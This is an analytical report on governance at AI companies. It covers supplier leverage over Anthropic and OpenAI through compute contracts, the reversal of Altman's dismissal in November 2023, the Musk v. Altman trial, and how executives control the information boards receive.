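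OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft fell sharply in 2025. Six days after the restructuring ended Microsoft's right of first refusal on new computing capacity, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in early 2026 that the company had relied on a single compute provider three years earlier and now worked with several. (The UK's competition authority also considered OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft's compute in its merger inquiry.)

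AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI has signed compute contracts with a face value of $730 billion, about a third of which ($250 billion) is with Microsoft. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion. Even if OpenAI never has to buy everything in those contracts, it has reduced its dependence on one supplier by taking on commitments it can meet only by growing very fast or raising a lot more money.

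### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic's stock-market listing made public far more of its supply contracts than OpenAI has ever had to disclose. Zinner reports from the final prospectus of November 2026 that Anthropic had roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 30.

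Anthropic will not necessarily pay the whole $900 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion in arrangements that either depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or carry termination rights. The firmest commitments are the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $276.2 billion according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes these whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. The one exception is that it can also end the Microsoft contract for blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

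Several suppliers also finance Anthropic, as *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes in detail. The last column of the table shows how much the suppliers depend on Anthropic in return. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated these figures in *Adding it Up* by dividing the yearly value of each contract by the supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Supplier's shares and financing | Contract's yearly value as a share of supplier's revenue |
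| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | 13.4% of the stock; up to $10 billion more on conditions | About 4% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | 14.6% of the stock; up to $15 billion more on conditions | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | Shares, including some bought in November 2026 | 2.1% |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion for a five-year chip lease | About $1 billion of shares; up to $42 billion in loans for rent | 39% |
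| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, but either side can cancel from early 2027 | Not among the November share buyers | 63% |

Anthropic announced that seven companies bought about $26.0 billion of its non-voting shares at the public price on the day after trading began. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, all of which make chips or memory or sell computing capacity. The agreements also limited how much of Anthropic the two largest investors could own, but each investor could waive its own limit. Amazon's limit was 12%, and it held 14.6% after the listing.

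The conditions on the financing indicate what suppliers want better than their shareholdings do. Google's remaining $10 billion depends partly on Anthropic meeting targets for revenue over the preceding twelve months, and Google can defer the money tied to those targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon's money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and has bought half that amount so far.

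Anthropic can use Broadcom's loans only to pay rent on Broadcom's own equipment. The loans carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic borrows during what the contract calls a breach period, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Interest compounds quarterly, so $1 billion borrowed at 9% grows to about $1.09 billion after a year.

All of these terms reward Anthropic for growing, taking more capacity or using a particular supplier's chips. None of the conditions that Zinner and Rijo describe concerns safety tests or release dates. A long delay to a model could still hold down revenue and so postpone Google's money. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets. But the targets and Amazon's capacity milestones are blacked out in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how close a delay would bring Anthropic to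 missing them.

### Money, chips and the right to walk away

Anthropic depends less on its suppliers' money than one might infer from these sums. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and estimated that it would net about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. The total, about $249 billion, is three and a half times the commitments due over the following year. Because of the listing, Google and AMD paid about $12.5 billion at closing that Anthropic could otherwise have drawn only by meeting their terms.

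Compute is harder to replace than money, because a company cannot buy time in a data centre that has not been built. Analysts disagree about whether compute or money will be scarcer. Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, reports growing fear among the lenders funding the boom. If Hoffman is right, lenders, including suppliers that lend, will gain influence even over companies that are well funded now.

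SpaceX has the clearest discretion over an important resource. Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the promised capacity. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. The first contract's fixed period ends in January 2027 and the second's in March, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. By the theory's three conditions alone, SpaceX would have a great deal of power over Anthropic. But Anthropic's contracts are worth 63% of SpaceX's revenue by Cape Fear Advisors' measure, so SpaceX would badly hurt itself by cancelling unless it had another customer ready.

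Broadcom is in a similar position. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "potential conflicts of interest" because Broadcom is both supplier and lender, and that these could affect Anthropic's access to compute. Some defaults could make much of the lease due at once, and Anthropic could use the loans only to a limited extent to cover it. But Broadcom has also agreed to absorb losses on a separate $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults, so carrying out a threat to push Anthropic into default would be expensive for Broadcom.

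The three big cloud providers depend much less on Anthropic as a customer. Amazon has more to lose as a shareholder than as a supplier. It valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

Anthropic's ties to its suppliers of computing power and money have certainly affected what it buys and how it pays. But there is no documented case of a supplier changing when Anthropic released a model, how long it tested one or what it told a government. The FTC staff report, which is heavily redacted, doesn't document one either. The evidence establishes only that suppliers have had the opportunity to influence Anthropic's decisions about safety.

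### Whether rival suppliers cancel out

One view is that when a company has several competing suppliers, none of them has much power over it. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that Claude was the first leading model on all three of the largest clouds, although Amazon remained its "primary cloud provider and training partner". If Google and Amazon each want a new model on their own cloud first, Anthropic can refuse both. OpenAI's departure from Amazon in 2016 shows that a customer with another supplier available can reject terms it dislikes.

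However, Anthropic has fewer real alternatives than its number of suppliers suggests. Patience notes that a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, is in doubt after Lambda missed a deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion with another, Nscale, depends on financing nobody has found yet. Most of the capacity belongs to the big cloud companies. He thinks using several suppliers protects Anthropic but also gives those big companies considerable influence over its costs, and so over the prices its customers pay.

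Rivalry between suppliers also protects a company only on questions where they disagree. Google and Amazon disagree about whose cloud Anthropic should use, but both earn more if it uses more cloud computing. *Amoral Drift* takes the opposite view, arguing from this shared interest that suppliers and other superstakeholders all push a company towards faster growth. The minimum payments add to this pressure even when suppliers do nothing. If Anthropic slowed down, its revenue could fall while its largest bills stayed the same. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace a majority of the directors, but the new directors would inherit the same contracts.

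This second view describes the suppliers' incentives well, but a safety body might still be able to offset them. A quarter of Anthropic's commitments for the coming year is about $18 billion, or 7% of the $249 billion. Anthropic could hold back a model for three months and still pay those bills, even if it earned nothing in the meantime. In practice, it would still earn money from its existing models. The contracts would be a much bigger obstacle to a slowdown of several years.

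The suppliers don't all want the same thing. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX build competing models and could gain customers if Anthropic fell behind. Amazon, as a shareholder with a lot at stake, also has reason to fear an accident that led to lawsuits or a ban, though it may not weigh that risk as the public would.

The suppliers' pressure is also difficult to separate from the company's own plans. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. A company with that strategy would want to grow quickly even if it owned all its data centres. Its suppliers make growth easier to finance and slowing down more expensive, but they may not have changed its plans.

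The SpaceX contracts could provide better evidence in 2027, because SpaceX will gain leverage on a known date. If Anthropic then reversed a decision that SpaceX disliked, and internal documents showed no other reason, the case for influence would be far stronger than it is from the contracts alone.

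## How the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive was reversed

Nobody yet knows how much of their leverage over Anthropic its suppliers would use, or how well it would work, but OpenAI's directors had such leverage used against them in November 2023. They dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. They had the legal right to dismiss him throughout, but gave in because they would probably have lost most of the company by holding out. Court exhibits and sworn testimony have since made these five days the best-documented test of formal against real authority at an AI company.

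### From Friday to Tuesday

OpenAI's board then had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were two of them. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority of six is four, so these four could dismiss Altman only if they all agreed.

On the evening of Thursday, November 16, the board told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would take over as interim chief executive. At noon on Friday the board told Altman he was dismissed, and OpenAI published the news immediately. GeekWire reports that Murati had told Microsoft, the largest investor, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. The announcement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he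 resigned from the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, who led research, and a handful of other researchers had also resigned by that night.

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. That evening he sent the details, which came from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft would set up a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence") to support Altman in whatever way he needed. It had the papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking on OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, nearly twice the $13 billion it had agreed to invest in OpenAI.

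Early on Sunday, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues "our best understanding" of the dismissal, which was that Sutskever had increasingly been at odds with Altman over a variety of issues. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces part of the email. Later on Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

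On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter to the board. They warned that they might resign and join the Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and stepped down. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

On Tuesday the remaining directors negotiated a new board with Altman, partly through Shear. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost theirs.

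After Sutskever changed his mind, the other three directors still had a majority, because the board had only four members once Altman and Brockman were gone. They could lawfully have kept Altman out and carried on with whatever was left of OpenAI.

The directors reversed their decision, but their legal position gave them some influence over the terms. Altman came back without a board seat, which he regained only in 2024, and he accepted an investigation into his dismissal. He also had to accept Summers, about whom he was plainly unenthusiastic.

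### Why the threat to leave worked

A company can usually replace ten researchers, but it can't easily replace nearly all its staff at once, especially when they could take their knowledge to a single competitor. California courts also won't enforce most contracts that bar employees from working for a rival. OpenAI's staff met the test of resource dependence because they were essential, they could decide for themselves whether to stay, and the board had no substitute for them.

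Employees can use this power only if they act together, and acting together is risky for each of them. Suppose an engineer holds $5 million of OpenAI shares that she will lose if she resigns. If she resigns alone, she loses the $5 million and OpenAI carries on. If she stays while most of her colleagues leave, her shares fall to $1 million. Each employee's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

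The letter helped employees guess what their colleagues would do, because each new signature made it more likely that a large group would leave. An employer that replaces the shares removes the need to guess. If Microsoft gives the engineer $5 million of its own stock, she has $5 million after leaving, whatever her colleagues do. If she stays, she has $5 million at best and $1 million at worst, so leaving is safer. Microsoft estimated that the pay and unvested shares of OpenAI's employees would cost it $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of 770 people.

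The timing complicates this explanation, because the estimate was internal and Scott publicly promised to match employees' pay only on Tuesday, after most of them had signed. Signing was also much easier than leaving, and some people surely signed because everyone around them had. Nobody knows how many would have gone to work at Microsoft, but the directors couldn't know either, and they would have found out only when it was too late to keep the company together.

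Some of the staff were certainly ready to resign before Microsoft made its offer. Pachocki and the others who left on Friday resigned before Nadella had sent Altman any plan. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Scott's account is second-hand, but it is better evidence than a public statement because he was writing to colleagues who needed accurate information.

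### What the other pressures could do alone

Before the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt, which gave staff a strong financial reason to want Altman back. But employees had no vote on the board, so their influence depended on threatening to leave, and the sale gave them a reason to stay, since anyone who resigned might miss it. It is hard to tell how many of those who signed the letter threatening to resign did so for the money. Others may have been loyal to Altman or thought that the board had behaved badly, and those who resigned on Friday risked losing their part in the sale before anyone had offered to compensate them.

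**Microsoft's offer.** The offer was powerful because so many of OpenAI's staff were willing to accept it. If they had been content to work for Shear, Microsoft would have gained Altman, Brockman and a few researchers, and OpenAI would have survived. Microsoft also already ran OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology, so a team that moved there could have resumed much of its work, which most employers couldn't have offered.

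Nadella made this point himself when he told the journalist Kara Swisher in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Musk's lawyer later presented the remark to Nadella as a description of control over OpenAI. Nadella answered that he had been talking about technology, and that Microsoft would still have had its position in AI if OpenAI had imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. His interpretation is reasonable, but it also helps to explain the board's weakness, because Microsoft could threaten to manage without OpenAI much more credibly than OpenAI's directors could threaten to manage without their staff.

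Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. They couldn't vote the directors out, and suing a nonprofit's board would have been slow and uncertain. They could refuse to put in more money, but that would have taken months to affect OpenAI, and the board expected to lose its staff within days. Their quickest option was to pull out of the share sale, which would have hurt the employees and made them angrier with the board.

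OpenAI's board gave little explanation for dismissing Altman. Other companies have dismissed chief executives with vaguer statements and met no resistance, but this board needed people to take its side. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the phrase about candour. The directors did have specific complaints, including that they had not been told about things such as the launch of ChatGPT, but employees deciding on Monday whether to sign the letter couldn't weigh complaints they had never heard. A fuller account might have kept some of the staff on the board's side, though many had worked with Altman for years and had presumably made up their minds about him.

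Of these pressures, the staff's threat to leave seems to have mattered most. Investors, the share sale and the board's poor explanation could make the directors' position difficult, but they couldn't leave the company without its staff. Microsoft's offer probably mattered next most, because it gave everyone the same place to go. Without it, the board might still have lost them. Nadella told the court that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Staff could have followed them, although any of these moves would have been slower and riskier for several hundred people than going to Microsoft.

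The directors' duty to OpenAI's mission may have made it harder for them to hold out. A nonprofit board can put its mission ahead of the survival of its business, but if the directors had held out, most of OpenAI's staff would have gone to work on the same technology at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them. Even a director who cared nothing for investors' money could conclude that the mission was safer with Altman at OpenAI than at Microsoft.

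### The candidates for the new board

On Tuesday, November 21, while negotiating his return, Altman texted with Nadella and Scott about who should sit on the new board. Nadella later added Smith to the conversation. The messages first became public with most of the names blacked out. GeekWire published the names after Nadella testified in May 2026.

Altman asked whether Microsoft would accept one candidate, and Nadella replied "No". Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board, but Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection. In court, Nadella acknowledged that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

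A link to Google would have been awkward for OpenAI too, since Google was its rival. The objection to Gordon is harder to justify from OpenAI's side. His knowledge of how Amazon dealt with its customers counted against him from Microsoft's point of view, but it might well have benefited OpenAI, which then relied on Microsoft for all its cloud computing.

The three executives suggested or praised eleven other people:

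| Who spoke for them | Candidates |
| --- | --- |
| Nadella | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Ursula Burns, former head of Xerox |
| Smith | Anne Sweeney, a former Disney television president; Leslie Kilgore, a former Netflix marketing chief |
| Scott | Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb; Amy Rao of Human Rights Watch; Emilie Choi of Coinbase; Julia Hartz, formerly of Eventbrite; Ciporra Herman, formerly of Facebook; Maynard Webb, formerly of LiveOps; Jeff Weiner, formerly of LinkedIn |

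(Scott also offered to quit for six months and do the job himself. He said that he wasn't really serious, and Nadella gave the idea a thumbs down.)

Of the eleven, only Desmond-Hellmann later joined the board, in March 2024. Later on Tuesday, Altman proposed to Microsoft a three-person board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, none of whom was among the eleven. Smith objected to Summers, calling him smart but "so mercurial" and too risky, and warned Altman that Summers would be deciding his future. Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the deal, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number. Summers joined the board and stayed for two years.

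The messages establish two of the three grades of evidence. Microsoft had an opportunity to influence the choice of directors, because Altman asked for its opinion. It also tried to influence that choice, at least in the cases of Greene and Gordon, for its own commercial reasons.

It is much harder to establish that Microsoft's opinion changed the board, because Altman was neither a director nor an employee that day and couldn't appoint anybody. For that to happen, Microsoft's opinion first had to change what Altman asked for, and his request then had to change what the remaining directors agreed to. The messages are mainly evidence about the first step. Altman evidently cared what Microsoft thought, since he asked about individual names and thanked the executives at the end for their "partnership and trust". He told them he looked forward to an arrangement "you can really depend on".

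Greene is the most likely case of Microsoft influencing who joined the board, since Scott firmly rejected her and she did not join. But earlier that day Altman had been expecting a board of five, and the final one had only three members, so most of the people under discussion would have been left out whatever Microsoft thought of them. Desmond-Hellmann's appointment also proves little. It came four months later, and a former head of the Gates Foundation is an obvious choice for the board of a large nonprofit, with or without Nadella's recommendation.

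GeekWire's earlier article described Microsoft's role as "closer to a shadow veto". That slightly overstates it, because Summers joined over Smith's objection. But Smith was not speaking for the whole company, and Nadella never rejected Summers. The appointment shows that Altman would go ahead despite one Microsoft executive's doubts. Nobody knows what he would have done if Nadella had refused.

Whatever its effect, the conversation also raises a problem, because the new board was going to oversee an investigation of Altman and he was discussing its members with an investor that had offered to employ him. Microsoft's offer was public, so the old directors could hardly have been surprised that Altman was talking to the company. But the published messages don't show whether they knew that Microsoft was commenting on individual candidates, or why it objected to two of them. This was fairly ordinary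 bargaining if the directors knew, but otherwise they were negotiating over names without knowing whose preferences they were hearing.

### Nadella's account

Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions about directors and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. He also denied ever demanding Altman's reinstatement. He called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". He had been "pretty surprised" by it and thought a director should have called him first, because he headed OpenAI's largest investor and partner.

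Musk's lawyers argued instead that the same texts showed how much influence Microsoft had over the nonprofit's board despite having no formal role in governing it.

Both accounts can be largely true. The board was legally free to ignore Nadella, and the published messages contain no demand to reinstate Altman and no threat to cut off computing power or money. But Microsoft's offer still weakened the board, because by Tuesday almost the whole staff had signed a letter naming Microsoft as the place they would go.

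Nadella may not have made the offer for that purpose. In his deposition he said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to join a competitor. Microsoft would have had reason to protect itself this way even if it had no view on who should run OpenAI. Nadella's motive matters for judging his conduct, but the directors would have faced the same choice regardless.

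One of Musk's lawyers asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested as directors had a background in AI safety. He replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep it from blowing up. OpenAI's largest investor was thus recommending people mainly for their ability to keep the business stable. An investor might sensibly want that after such a week, but the nonprofit's board existed to put the mission ahead of the business.

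Because Musk's side selected the exhibits, they also give a lopsided view of the crisis. Microsoft was a defendant, so Musk's side had reason to publish its executives' messages. Far less is public about what the remaining directors said to one another, what Shear told them, or how employees organised the letter. Anyone who reads mostly Microsoft's messages will tend to overestimate its influence. The messages are genuine, and Microsoft's lawyers could put them in context at trial, but they can't show how Microsoft's influence compared with that of people whose messages are unpublished. Even the order of Tuesday's messages is unclear, because the times in GeekWire's account are inconsistent.

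### *Musk v. Altman*

The lawsuit that produced these documents was mainly about earlier events. Elon Musk had donated $38 million to OpenAI before leaving its board in 2018. He sued in August 2024, claiming that his donations had created a charitable trust (money the recipient must use for a particular charitable purpose) and that Altman and Brockman had breached it by building a for-profit business that made them rich. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

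To succeed against Microsoft, Musk had to prove that the company actually knew of a breach and substantially assisted it, and that he had sued in time. Jay Jurata, one of Microsoft's lawyers, set out these elements in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). Microsoft argued that nobody had told it about conditions on Musk's donations and that its own checks had found none. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the claim was strong enough to go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

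At the trial of Musk's suit, Toner and McCauley testified about why they had dismissed Altman in November 2023. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited the dismissal, and Microsoft's part in reversing it, as supporting evidence that Altman and Brockman were dishonest and no longer served the charity's mission. Musk did not ask the court to rule that Microsoft had unlawfully influenced the choice of directors.

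On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have departed from it, but she accepted it and immediately dismissed the claims. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding.

Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. He filed on August 5, 2024, so the claim was too late if he had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021. Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, report that the jury found he had. Musk maintained that the breach was not complete, or that he wasn't aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The cut-off for his other claim against OpenAI, unjust enrichment, was a year later, in August 2022, according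 to The American Bazaar.

In September 2020, Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which became some of the most damaging evidence that he had sued too late. Microsoft's lawyer ended his closing argument by telling the jurors to remember the tweet. The lawyer only had to show that Musk believed this by 2020, and so could have sued much earlier, without agreeing that it was true.

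The jury never decided whether Microsoft had done anything wrong. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only two of the verdict form's eight questions. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* explains that once they had found both claims against OpenAI too late, the form's instructions required them to skip the rest, including the questions about aiding and abetting. The judge then dismissed the claim against Microsoft along with the others. Microsoft welcomed what it called the jury's decision to dismiss the claims as untimely, which is right about the outcome but slightly overstates how much the jury had decided.

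In Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the verdict was substantive, while Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed that there was no finding on the breach itself. Savitt has a point, because the jury did have to decide a disputed fact: what Musk knew and when. But the latest cut-off date that the jury applied was in August 2022, more than a year before the board dismissed Altman. A finding about what Musk knew by then can't show whether Microsoft influenced the board in November 2023.

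A verdict on the merits might not have settled how much influence Microsoft had over OpenAI. Microsoft would have won if it had not known of any trust, however great its influence, and it could have lost because of its investments even if its executives had never discussed a director. The trial was a poor place to learn about influence over safety because Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety and refused to let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it.

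She had considered a question closer to influence in March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Musk's side had alleged that Microsoft and OpenAI broke competition law by agreeing to keep investors away from rivals. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she wrote that Microsoft's large investment did not by itself support such a finding, and that a close business relationship "cannot by itself impute the one's behavior to the other". An alleged agreement between companies is a narrower matter than influence, but she too declined to treat an opportunity as proof of anything more.

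Musk announced that he would appeal. Some of his competition claims were still before the court, so he needed permission to appeal before the case ended. He had asked for it by May 22, 2026, and OpenAI had opposed the request. If he wins on the time limit, the claims about the charitable trust will still have to go back to be decided, and the skipped questions about Microsoft may be answered. The events of November 2023 had already led the UK's competition authority to ask whether Microsoft had gained control over OpenAI.

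## Executives' control over what boards know

OpenAI's directors had trouble with Sam Altman over information before November 2023, when staff opposition defeated their attempt to remove him. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors who dismissed him, testified that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what he told it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial that she had joined in 2018 believing OpenAI's structure would help it resist pressure from investors. The structure could do this only if executives kept the board informed.

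Executives control what every board knows to some degree. Outside directors usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year, while the chief executive is at work every day and normally decides what goes into the board's papers and onto its agenda. Chief executives often suggest new directors, and they influence the pay and promotion of the staff who could tell the board that something is wrong. If the technology is hard to understand, the people best able to explain it usually work for the chief executive.

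For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), the economists Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The directors saw only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed. They disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time and asked for further information on 8% of the issues. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that the directors were weak, because chief executives may have dropped proposals they expected the board to reject. But directors who see only one option can only accept it, reject it or ask for more.

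### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Board members Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner had no advance notice and found out from screenshots on social media, according to deposition testimony reviewed by GeekWire. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but she thought it showed that OpenAI's procedures for decisions affecting its mission were inadequate.

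Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence, but it agrees with that of two directors who have no such ties to him.

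In a court filing that GeekWire reviewed, Altman described ChatGPT as a "research preview" built on technology that OpenAI already had. He said the directors had discussed plans for a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed them about this release.

The two accounts are compatible. A director can know that the company is working on a chat product without knowing that it will release one on Wednesday. If she knows only the general plan, she can't ask how staff tested this version or whether the company is ready for users.

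Altman's defence works better as an account of his intentions than as a justification for not telling the board. OpenAI soon had to turn away millions of people for lack of computing capacity, which suggests it hadn't expected a major launch. A chief executive who expects a small demonstration has little reason to tell the board about it. But the directors were supposed to judge for themselves what mattered to the mission, and because nobody told them about the launch, Altman in effect made that judgment for them, which he could do without deceiving anyone. Nothing in the testimony shows that the directors would have delayed ChatGPT if they had known.

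### Altman's outside interests

Toner made a more serious complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. According to Fortune (2024), she said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, although he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. He had given up control of it the month before. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly and had always meant this to be temporary. That may well be true, but the directors couldn't check whether the arrangement was harmless if they didn't know about it.

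In a May 2026 letter, the US House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for all its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. The letter cites press reports that the old board had known little about Altman's personal investments. It also cites a report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million of his own money. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value.

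The letter relies on newspapers and proves nothing against Altman, but it includes a report that some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the Helion deal because they worried that their comments might end up in court. If staff won't put their doubts in writing, directors will have no record of them to consult later.

The new board had set up an audit committee to review conflicts of this kind, and the House committee asked for its papers too. The public is less likely to see them. OpenAI had long promised in its tax filings that anyone could inspect its conflict-of-interest rules, but when WIRED asked for them, the company said its policy had changed, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*.

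### Sutskever's memos

By the autumn of 2023 the outside directors wanted information that didn't come from Altman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, supplied it. He testified in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

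Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. Its first page accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Greg Brockman, and MLex (2025) reported that the judge in Musk's lawsuit later ordered him to hand it over.

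The directors who received Sutskever's memo about Altman depended heavily on another executive, Mira Murati, who had supplied most or all of its screenshots. In one passage, Sutskever claimed that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from a colleague, and he never checked with the colleague.

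In another passage, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought of the company's internal safety review of new models. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon either. Under questioning, he said he didn't know whether the model concerned, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". In the memo, he suggested people for the directors to interview, but he knew of no director who had interviewed them.

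The accusations could be true even though they were poorly checked. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her. She also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. That makes her criticism more believable than it would be if she had wanted his job. Toner told the court that there was no single cause, only a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

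David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, was asked about the same model. He said a board could not accept a chief executive who released it without a safety review and misled colleagues about the need for one, even if the model turned out to be safe. That standard is sensible, but Schizer was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove.

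The directors' secrecy probably weakened their evidence. If they had interviewed a dozen people, Altman would almost certainly have heard about it while he could still rally his staff. Without a source of information independent of management, the directors had to choose between acting on thin evidence and warning the person they were investigating. Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience. In *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, Atkins (2026) likewise reports that experts blamed poor governance more than bad legal advice.

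The directors also had reason to hurry, because the board's membership might change. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and that at one point he supported her leaving. If Toner had left and an ally of Altman had replaced her, the November vote on removing him would have tied three to three, and he would have kept his job.

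### The WilmerHale review

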